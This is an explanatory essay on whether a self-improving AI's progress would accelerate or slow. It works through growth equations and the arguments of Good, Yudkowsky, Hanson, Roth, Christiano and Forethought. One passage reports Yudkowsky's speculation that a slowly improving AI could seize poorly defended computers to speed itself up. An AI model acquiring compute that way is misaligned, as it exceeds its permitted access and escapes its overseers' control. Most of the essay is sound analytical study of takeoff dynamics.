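# Whether a self-improving AI would speed up without limit or slow down

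## The feedback loop and what speeding up or slowing down means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form in 1965, when he predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Parts of the process already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites AI systems that discovered a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve existing ones. Researchers disagree about whether progress would keep speeding up once AI does most or all of this work, or slow down as improvements become harder to find.

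Suppose an AI system can do every task in AI research and runs on a fixed stock of computer chips. It finds an improvement, such as a method that halves the computing power each copy needs. The same chips can then run twice as many copies, so research goes faster. But the system found the easy improvement first, so the next one takes more work to find or brings a smaller gain. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the extra research capacity outweighs these diminishing returns.

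Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this loop with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model measures progress in research papers, and each AI system writes one a month. It starts with one system. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Suppose each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. Two systems then take three months to write the next six papers, four systems take four and a half months to write the next eighteen, and each doubling continues to take 50% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this slowdown a "fizzle".

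If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and the whole infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the research force grows faster than the difficulty. At the tipping point, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The number of researchers has also doubled, so every doubling takes two months.

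### The power law

One equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability. Most recent models measure it by how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the absolute rate of progress, meaning the amount by which capability rises per unit of time. The constant k sets the initial speed. The feedback exponent p says how strongly present capability drives further progress: when capability rises by 1%, the absolute rate changes by about p%. (Ord writes r for this exponent, a letter that other authors in this literature keep for a related quantity, the returns to research.)

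Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the percentage by which capability rises per unit of time. As capability increases, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

The table compares five values of p. In each case, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

| p | Capability after t years | Year 9 | Year 100 | Absolute rate, year 100 | Growth rate, year 100 |
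|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 0.2t) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.02 a year | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.9 | 11 | 0.1 a year | 0.9% |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.1 | 36 | 0.6 a year | 1.7% |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.5 | 22,026 | 2,203 a year | 10% |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 10 | infinite at year 10 | – | – |

When p is below 0, every gain in capability lowers the absolute rate of progress, which shrinks towards zero. Capability still passes every finite level given enough time. Ord's table of growth patterns includes the extreme case p = −999, in which capability grows without bound, roughly as the thousandth root of time.

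When p = 0, capability rises by the same amount each year, so growth is linear. When p is between 0 and 1, capability rises by a larger amount every year, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. For example, when p = 1/2, capability grows as the square of time. When p = 1, growth is exponential.

When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and capability in the model reaches infinity at a definite date, as in the eight-month example. Ord calls this singular growth. With the table's starting values, that date is 10 years away if p is 2 and 100 years away if p is 1.1.

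Economists call p = 1 a "knife-edge" because even the slightest change in the exponent eventually produces a different kind of growth. With p at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, capability after five years is 1.63, 1.65 and 1.67, differences too small for any existing measure of AI capability to detect reliably. After fifty years it is 58, 148 and 1,024. Ord concludes that when the exponent is near 1, rough and noisy measurements are not enough to predict the loop's future course.

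### Ways of slowing to zero

A claim that progress "converges to zero" may refer to the growth rate, to the absolute rate, or to a ceiling on capability itself.

The growth rate falls toward zero for every p below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this whole range "fizzling out". The label fits the growth rate but can mislead about absolute gains. In the row for p = 1/2, the growth rate has dropped from 10% to 1.7% by year 100, yet capability is rising six times as fast in absolute terms as it did at the start.

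The absolute rate of growth falls toward zero only when p is below 0. Each year then adds less capability than the year before, which is slowing in the everyday sense, but there is still no level at which capability stops growing.

A ceiling is a level that capability never exceeds, and no value of p produces one. Ord points out that diminishing returns work the same way at every scale in the standard models, so they cannot halt the rise on their own, and a modeller has to add the ceiling separately. One common way is to subtract a term that starts small and later dominates, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where growth looks exponential at first and then flattens at K. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), instead lower the returns to research by a fixed amount with every doubling of software efficiency, until the returns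 reach zero at the ceiling.

In these models, if capability has a ceiling, both its absolute rate of increase and its growth rate fall to zero. If the absolute rate falls to zero, so does the growth rate. But both rates can fall to zero without a ceiling, and the growth rate can fall to zero when the absolute rate does not. An argument that the growth rate will fall therefore does not show that AI will stay below any particular level of capability, although it may show that reaching that level would take a very long time. With the table's starting values, a hundredfold increase takes about 46 years if p is 1, 180 years if p is 1/2, 990 years if p is 0, and about 50,000 years if p is −1. In practice, growth with p = −1 is hard to tell from a ceiling, but growth with p = 1/2 is not.

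### Meanings of "explosion"

Authors use "intelligence explosion" just as loosely. The computer scientist Aaron Roth used it to mean exponential growth, and in his post *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model* (2018) he took "singularity" to be a metaphor for the same thing. A commenter replied that few advocates of AI safety expect exponential growth, and that a more common forecast is growth faster than exponential until natural resources run short. Roth himself noted that exponential growth need not look explosive. A savings account grows exponentially, but nobody expects to retire on a deposit of a few dollars.

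Others reserve the word for super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues use a more exact term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for a rising growth rate with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They use "intelligence explosion" only when capability goes to infinity in finite time.

Under a power law, every p above 1 gives both a rising growth rate and a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord shows that other equations can give the first without the second. One is dA/dt = A log(A), whose right-hand side grows slightly faster than A. The doubling times shrink roughly in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which has an infinite sum. Capability therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. In the eight-month example, by contrast, each doubling takes three quarters as long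 as the last, so the doubling times have a finite sum. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is super-exponential but doesn't prove that there will be a singularity. Ord also argues that singular growth becomes much harder to reach once a model includes the time that each round of the loop takes.

Another usage concerns only speed, whatever the shape of the curve. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year or less, with thresholds at three and ten years. Progress could be compressed this much without accelerating forever. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A fizzle can also be fast. Eth and Davidson describe one in which efficiency first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one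 before. The second doubling takes 41 days and the fifth takes 100, yet capability still rises about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. A singular path can be slow for decades. With p at 1.1 and the table's starting values, capability has not doubled after six years.

The choice of scale complicates all of these labels. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs that improve linearly in Elo are improving exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same programs fit p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the odds scale. Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. We can't say whether growth is super-exponential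 or slowing without specifying the measure. This is one reason economists prefer to count AI work per unit of computing power, which at least has natural units.

### Nobody expects a literal infinity

Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. Forethought's models include physical limits for this reason. If a model predicts infinite capability on a certain date, something outside the model must have begun to limit growth by that date.

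The model may still be useful up to that point. Exponential growth describes the early spread of an animal population well, even though overcrowding later stops it. Similarly, a singular curve might describe an AI feedback loop for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, the curve could describe most of the rise well before becoming inaccurate near the end.

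Ord finds one harmless exception. If capability is measured as the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, the measure becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable on the tasks in question, which is possible for a narrow set of tasks. This infinity comes from the choice of measure and does not imply unlimited intelligence.

### Where the exponent comes from

The power law does not explain why p has one value and not another. Most recent models derive the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced to describe research by people. In the notation that Ord uses, the equation of Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, is:

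dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Jones wrote about whole economies, so his A stands for the level of technology. In the AI case, A stands for the efficiency of algorithms. The other symbols have the following meanings.

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. When research effort rises by 1%, progress speeds up by λ%. It is below 1 when parallel researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 41% faster.
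- β (beta) is the idea-difficulty parameter. It says how fast new improvements get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it.

Economic growth models before Jones's made the growth rate proportional to the amount of research. But the number of researchers had grown enormously over the previous century while economic growth had not sped up, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts. Jones accounted for this by assuming that further advances get harder as technology improves, which means a β above zero.

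If the number of researchers stays constant, Jones's equation is a power law with exponent 1 − β. This exponent is below 1, so the growth rate falls towards zero. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which requires more and more researchers. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on the growth of the population, which supplies the researchers. Under steady growth, each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is called the returns to research, r.

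AI changes where the researchers come from. In a later paper Jones himself named the prospect that AI could augment or even replace people in research. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which algorithms use it:

L = CA

Doubling A now doubles the research force on the same chips, exactly as in the toy model. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

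dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power constant, the bracket on the right is a constant and plays the part of k. The feedback exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

and it exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same kind of condition by adding up feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect the search for new ones directly, which contributes 1 − β, and they also supply more research labour, which contributes λ. The loop accelerates if the sum is above 1.

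Small differences in the parameters can switch the loop between speeding up and slowing down. With λ at 0.5, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.25 and p = 1.1, while a β of 0.6 gives r = 0.83 and p = 0.9. Eth and Davidson's two examples, which assume no duplication and so set λ to 1, are further apart. Tripling the number of papers for each doubling gives r = 0.63 and p = 0.42, while multiplying that number by 1.5 gives r = 1.71 and p = 1.42.

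The formula also implies that the absolute rate of progress declines only if difficulty rises steeply enough for β to exceed 1 + λ. In the toy model, each doubling would have to take more than four times as many papers as the last. With λ at 0.5, r would have to be below one third. If r is between one third and 1, the growth rate falls while the absolute gains keep getting larger.

The derivation makes simplifications that could understate or overstate the acceleration. It lets AI improve only in efficiency, which adds more copies of the same researcher without making any of them cleverer. Ord therefore regards the result as something of a lower bound, and says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. The derivation also treats labour as the only input to research. Davidson and Houlden add a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, which makes extra labour count for less.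 This reduces λ to λα, where α is a number below 1 that measures how much research output depends on thinking rather than experiments. If α is one half, r has to exceed 2 before the loop accelerates. λ and β also need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of the feedback to change as capability rises, so a loop can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating well before it reaches any ceiling.

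## The case for an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think the feedback exponent p will be above 1 once AI systems do the research, and will stay above 1 while capability rises a long way. The early versions of the argument do not mention an exponent, and the first contains no numbers.

### Good's argument and its missing step

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

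The premises support only one round of improvement. A machine that designs better than any person can build a second machine that is better still. For an explosion, the second machine has to build a third, the third a fourth, and so on, without the gains shrinking or the rounds growing longer. Ord writes out this chain, and his definition of recursive self-improvement covers chains that explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or quickly fizzle. Which of these happens depends on whether each machine's design ability grows faster than the difficulty of its job, a comparison Good left out. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but its job is harder because the first machine has already made the easiest improvements.

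The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose instead that each increase is half the previous one, so successive machines improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine is then better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers's thesis rules this out, but it does not cover how long each round takes, so progress would still slow if every round took longer than the last.

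### Forty breakthroughs a year

In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an AI that starts making forty breakthroughs a year on 1 January, or one every nine days, and becomes 10% faster with each one. The first arrives around 10 January, the second on 18 January and the third on 25 January. By late on 29 March, the AI is making a breakthrough every second.

This growth is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite by a finite date. Alexander called it exponential, but exponential growth stays finite at every date. The waiting times between breakthroughs form a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed fraction of the one before, so their sum is finite. At forty breakthroughs a year, the first wait is 9.125 days. If each wait is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 9.125/(1 − 0.9), or about 91 days. If instead the AI's speed rises by 10% with each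 breakthrough, each wait is 1/1.1 of the last, and the total is about 100 days. Either way, infinitely many breakthroughs happen before the middle of April.

The table compares the intervals that Alexander gave with the intervals that each reading implies.

| Date | Alexander's interval | Each wait 10% shorter | Speed up 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of February | about 7 days | 6.7 days | 6.9 days |
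| Start of March | about 3 days | 3.5 days | 3.9 days |
| 20 March | 1 day | 1.4 days | 2.2 days |
| Late on 29 March | 1 second | 8 hours | 1.2 days |
| End of the series | – | 2 April | 11 April |

Alexander's dates up to 20 March fit a series in which each wait is 10% shorter than the one before fairly well, but his last date is a few days too early. In such a series, the time left is always ten times the next wait, so breakthroughs don't reach a rate of one per second until the final ten seconds.

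In terms of the power law, the example has p = 2. Each breakthrough raises capability by a fixed percentage, which would give p = 1 if breakthroughs came at a steady rate. Rising capability also makes them more frequent, which adds another 1 to the exponent. If each breakthrough instead added a fixed amount of speed, equal to 10% of the starting level, growth really would be exponential. The AI would then need almost three and a half years to reach one breakthrough a second. (Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defended percentage gains in his reply to Roth.)

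The example also assumes that the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first, so the idea-difficulty parameter β is zero. It shows how fast a loop without diminishing returns would run, but it is not evidence that AI research is such a loop. Alexander expected the process to stop at some physical limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar series in 1985. In his model the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one, so the series ends at year eight. This is again growth with p = 2. Halving the doubling time every round is a strong assumption, but far weaker speed-ups also give a finite sum. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the series ends after 20 years. If each takes 1% less time, it ends after 200 years.

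However, a very weak speed-up may never matter in practice. In the 1% case, the doubling time takes a century to fall from two years to one, and by then capability has doubled 69 times. A real system would probably have reached a physical limit long before anyone noticed an explosion. To support the predictions people actually make, the speed-up must be strong enough to become large before the room for improvement runs out.

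### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the gain from this process the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argues that Good's thesis depends on how large these returns are.

He introduces the idea with an analogy to a nuclear reactor. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first man-made critical reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, the factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without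 them. If the factor had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a nuclear explosion the factor may be about 2.3.

Yudkowsky says that he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, and uses the factor to sort three views of AI.

- In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. Most problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back.
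- In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1. AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1 and the gains return quickly, because the AI can rewrite its software or acquire more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

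The reactor example also shows that the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain per round, so Ord's argument about generation time is relevant here. If the gain and the length of each round stay constant, growth is only exponential. Growth is super-exponential only if the gain keeps rising or the rounds keep getting shorter.

### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that the combustion case was unlikely, because a process that can improve other processes should either stall or explode when it is turned on itself (*Recursive Self-Improvement*, blog post, 1 December 2008). The sequel, *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), illustrates the claim with a bond. Total earnings rise in a straight line if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially if the owner reinvests it, because the output then feeds back into the input.

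In Yudkowsky's account, humans accumulated knowledge while their brains stayed roughly the same, and the result was roughly exponential progress. An AI could use that knowledge to improve the thinking that produced it. He argued that it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve after such a change. Progress should either peter out rapidly or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely fast rise. It would take a path between the two only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

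Yudkowsky also gave examples of self-improvement that stalls. A compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and perhaps run 50% faster, but it cannot repeat the gain. Eurisko, an AI program that modified its own rules for finding good strategies, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. He thought these programs were too weak to find further improvements, but that a sufficiently capable AI could keep finding them.

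Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of the same body size, so each step toward human intelligence did not require exponentially more brain. Natural selection also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the preceding stage. If the difficulty did not rise steeply for a blind search, he reasoned, an intelligent designer should not expect it to do so just above the human level.

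This evidence counts against the most extreme diminishing returns, in which all the work yields almost no improvement. It can't be used to estimate β, because nobody knows how to compare the step from one hominid species to the next with a doubling of AI capability. Yudkowsky himself called such biological analogies "always fraught", and in 2013 described his summary of the hominid record as "incredibly oversimplified".

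The keyhole argument is correct that, under a power law, only p = 1 keeps the growth rate steady indefinitely. But at other values the rate may change slowly. With p at 0.9 or 1.1, the growth rate changes tenfold only after capability has risen ten-billion-fold, whereas with p at 2, a tenfold rise in capability is enough. Growth would therefore look steady over any period likely to matter for a range of exponents around 1. How close to 1 they must be depends on how much capability can rise before some other factor intervenes.

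Phil Goetz raised a related objection in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. He asked how Yudkowsky could know that a moderate path was unlikely after saying that jumps, bottlenecks and new insights made the path impossible to predict mathematically. Yudkowsky answered that one can judge an asteroid unlikely to pass through a small region of space without predicting its exact path. He argued that the rates of progress people could comfortably follow are likewise a narrow band among all possible rates, so an AI would probably progress much more slowly or much faster.

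That answer works only if the rate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a very wide range. Goetz replied that it is not, because the loop would start at a human pace. People would do all the early work on improving the AI, possibly for many years, and the AI would depend on the human economy for a time afterwards. This argument has grown stronger, because AI systems have taken on AI research one task at a time and their developers still direct the work.

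Yudkowsky also described ways an intelligence explosion could happen without relying on the loop alone. An AI improving too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers or rent large numbers of them. He argued that even if 10,000 times as much computing power made its search for improvements only ten times as effective, this could turn a stalled process into a growing one. Such a jump uses outside resources, so it would not by itself be a self-sustaining acceleration, but it could start one if p was already above 1 and progress had been too slow to notice.

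### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared, and they later published the debate as a book. Hanson expected fast progress. He had modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human brains do skilled work, and concluded that it would double in size within months. He mainly doubted what he calls a "local" explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of this scenario, in which one AI system and a small team start with tiny resources by global standards and pull ahead after finding a big innovation in the AI's design.

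In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) also disputes that the ability to redesign a mind is special. He accepts that it would be new and could help AI improve itself. But he counts many dozens of factors that have affected growth over the last few million years, and only three events in which overall growth rates rose greatly, suddenly and permanently. He concludes that one more factor is unlikely to cause an explosion, unless there is some reason to think this kind is more powerful than most.

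Yudkowsky argues that self-improving AI would be different because no earlier factor changed the design of the human brain. People invented farming and science but could not use the gains to speed up their neurons. Hanson's historical comparison, with three cases in several dozen, is a good reason to start with a low but not negligible probability. Whether to raise it depends on how strong the new feedback is, which cannot be determined from the history of growth or from the fact that the feedback is new. Later writers tried to measure its strength.

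### Automated AI research

In their March 2025 Forethought report, Eth and Davidson start from AI that can do all the work of a remote AI researcher and ask what happens if such systems improve only software, on a fixed stock of chips. This modern version of the argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses every human thinker, or a single brilliant innovation. It also avoids an older objection, that better chips take years to design and manufacture, because developers can use better software almost at once.

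The first effect is a jump in the number of researchers. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train such a system in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, AI would do far more research than the people now in the field.

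In another scenario, the increase in research is small at first. The earliest systems able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, so ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. The large increase would come later, as efficiency gains shortened that time.

Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. As a "ballpark figure", they suggest that the added researchers might cut this to a month or two. That would be a one-time speed-up from a larger workforce. An explosion requires the doubling times to keep shrinking afterwards, which happens when r is above 1. After allowing for the fixed supply of chips, their best guess for r is roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the tipping point.

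Two points suggest that a self-improving AI could go a long way before reaching a limit. Humans are probably not close to the greatest possible intelligence, because they were just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first fully automated researchers will also probably need far more computation in training than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. Neither point shows that the improvements along the way are easy enough to keep r above 1.

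Eth and Davidson discuss two further obstacles: the computing power that experiments use and the months it takes to train a new system. They think AI researchers could get around both, for example by learning more from small experiments and using some efficiency gains to shorten training. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people do not prevent it, though they say they cannot be confident either way.

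### The 2026 statement

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al.) presented the same position with much wider support. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also among them, so the paper partly restates their argument and does not independently confirm it. The support from researchers inside the leading companies is still notable, since they see more of the automation than outsiders do.

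An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mechanism is the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe, and the AI workforce becomes smarter and faster as well as larger.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the companies employ.

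The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than current systems. It counts how many eight-hour runs the chips can support, but does not show that each run would be worth a day of an expert's work. If the first expert-level systems need a thousand times as many tokens, the central estimate falls to 20,000, which still exceeds the human workforce, though by a much smaller margin.

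The paper then considers possible frictions. According to the paper, the available estimates suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, the evidence on computing power for experiments is mixed, and a shortage of training data would matter more in some fields than in others. The paper offers indirect evidence that fast enough automation elsewhere could compensate for tasks that remain hard to automate, but no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

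A supplement to the paper estimates how fast the loop might accelerate if only diminishing returns slowed it. The average of published estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and p is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the previous one. The supplement starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

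In this model, the infinite series of doublings takes less than 19 months. The paper rejects that outcome, arguing that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware has a maximum speed and that r must eventually fall below 1. The 17-month figure is therefore useful only if r stays near 1.4 while software quality rises several hundredfold.

The wait for a tenfold acceleration also depends on λ, even when r stays the same. The 17-month estimate uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually expect duplicated work to push λ below 1. A λ of 1 lengthens the wait to about 23 months, and a λ of 0.5 to about 44, because the speed-up from each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β. All of these times would be shorter if the calculation included an immediate jump from adding millions of automated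 researchers, instead of starting at the current pace.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious than Good or Yudkowsky. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, but they do not estimate the probability of an explosion. They describe a "coherent pathway" consistent with preliminary, mixed and partly indirect evidence, and they accept that measured productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

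## The case for slowing progress

In Scott Alexander's example of forty breakthroughs a year, every breakthrough helps the AI as much as the one before. In 2018 Aaron Roth worked out what happens if each one helps less. He described himself as an outside observer and his model as a toy, but later economic models also use its central quantity.

### Roth's model

The model tracks two quantities. R is the research completed so far, roughly the number of breakthroughs. I is the intelligence of the AI system, which plays the part of capability. The AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence:

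dR/dt = I

Its intelligence depends on the research it has accumulated:

I = f(R)

The function f describes how well research pays. Roth compares f(R) = R to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. If later research helps less than earlier research, f still rises but its curve flattens. His main example is f(R) = R^α with α below 1. When α is 1/2, doubling intelligence takes four times as much research, and when α is 1/3 it takes eight times as much. (Davidson and Houlden use the letter α for something else, the weight of thinking in research.)

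Putting the two equations together gives dR/dt = R^α. Dividing both sides by R^α and integrating, with R = 1 at the start, gives:

(R^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) = t

Solving for R, and then raising R to the power α to get intelligence:

R = (1 + (1−α)t)^(1/(1−α))

I = (1 + (1−α)t)^(α/(1−α))

After many steps the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and intelligence grows as ((1−α)t)^(α/(1−α)), a fixed power of time. Differentiating I = R^α gives dI/dt = αI^(2−1/α), so the feedback exponent is p = 2 − 1/α.

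| α | p | Intelligence at time t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1 | √(1 + 2t/3) | 8.2 | 26 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 + t/2 | 51 | 501 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | (1 + t/3)² | 1,179 | 111,779 |
| 1 | 1 | e^t | 3 × 10^43 | 2 × 10^434 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1/(1 − t)² | infinite at t = 1 | – |

If α is 1/3, each step adds less intelligence than the last. At 1/2, each step adds the same amount, and at 2/3 each adds more, but growth is still only quadratic. Growth is exponential only if α is exactly 1. Roth added in a postscript, crediting Hadi Elzayn, that any value above 1 makes intelligence infinite in finite time.

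Roth also tried a more pessimistic function, f(R) = log R, in which each extra point of intelligence takes about 2.7 times as much research as the one before. Intelligence reaches 17 after about 1.5 million steps and 30 after about 370 billion.

He concluded that the story of an exponential explosion "crucially relies" on AI design being one of the rare tasks without any diminishing returns. He thought this unlikely and contrary to experience.

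The conclusion is correct for the model, but it concerns the shape of the growth curve, not how long the growth takes. One step is the time the AI, at its starting level, would need to repeat all the research done so far. With α at 2/3, a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes 92 steps, which is 92 years if a step lasts a year, but less than eight years if a step lasts a month. Many people would call the faster case an explosion, even though the growth is quadratic.

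A commenter on the post asked whether Roth had plotted the right quantity. If R measures what the AI knows how to do, then R is the better measure of capability, and I is only the rate at which R rises. R grows as the 1.5th power of time when α is 1/3, as the square when α is 1/2 and as the cube when α is 2/3, so knowledge accumulates faster and faster in all three cases. Both quantities switch to exponential growth at α = 1.

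Roth's α is the same quantity as r, the returns to research. If parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, capability in Jones's equation is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, and 1/β is r. Roth's claim that α is below 1 therefore means that r is below 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is roughly 0.5 to 2, so r could be below or above 1.

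The comparison also shows what Roth meant by "no diminishing returns". When α is 1, β is also 1, so each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the doubling before it. Someone who counts progress in doublings would say returns are already diminishing.

### Fixed amounts or percentages

In his reply to Roth, Paul Christiano objected to treating α = 1 as an extreme case. He wrote that assuming a constant amount of extra effort doubles efficiency is nearly as natural as assuming that doubling the effort doubles the result. In practice, he thought, a clever trick more often improves efficiency by 10% than by a fixed amount.

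The gap between fixed gains and percentage gains widens as capability rises. Suppose a system starts at 100 units and its first discovery adds 10. It needs 90 discoveries in total to reach 1,000 if each adds 10 units, but about 25 if each adds 10%. If the percentage gains stay constant, f is exponential and eventually rises faster than any power of R, so they can shrink somewhat before α falls below 1.

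Christiano said that only data could settle which assumption is better, and he pointed to semiconductors. The industry's output and research spending had both grown exponentially, but research spending had grown much more slowly. For example, if chip performance doubles every two years and cumulative research doubles every eight, performance doubles four times for each doubling of research, so α is 4. He also cited a database of performance curves for many technologies, most of them plotted on exponential scales. The database does not record research spending, so he said only that returns above 1 are "probably quite common".

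The strength of this evidence depends on how improvements in chips translate into intelligence. A chip that performs twice as many operations is not obviously twice as intelligent. The inference is stronger for software efficiency, because more efficient AI software directly increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Another commenter complained that Roth had not defined a scale for intelligence, so the same AI could fit either forecast.

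Christiano also objected that Roth held the amount of machinery fixed. In many growth models, output depends on the number of machines multiplied by the quality of the technology, and people can spend that output on more machines or more research. Suppose that research improves technology only weakly, as R^ε, where R is accumulated research and ε is a small positive number. If machines and research grow in proportion, output is proportional to R × R^ε, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to R^(1+ε). The exponent is above 1 however small ε is.

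The result is singular growth from almost any returns to research. Christiano expected this path to take years, not weeks, because somebody has to build the machines and extract the raw materials. The objection doesn't affect Roth's result for a fixed stock of chips, which is the case Eth and Davidson analyse. But it means that a loop that slows down in software could still accelerate once AI also builds hardware.

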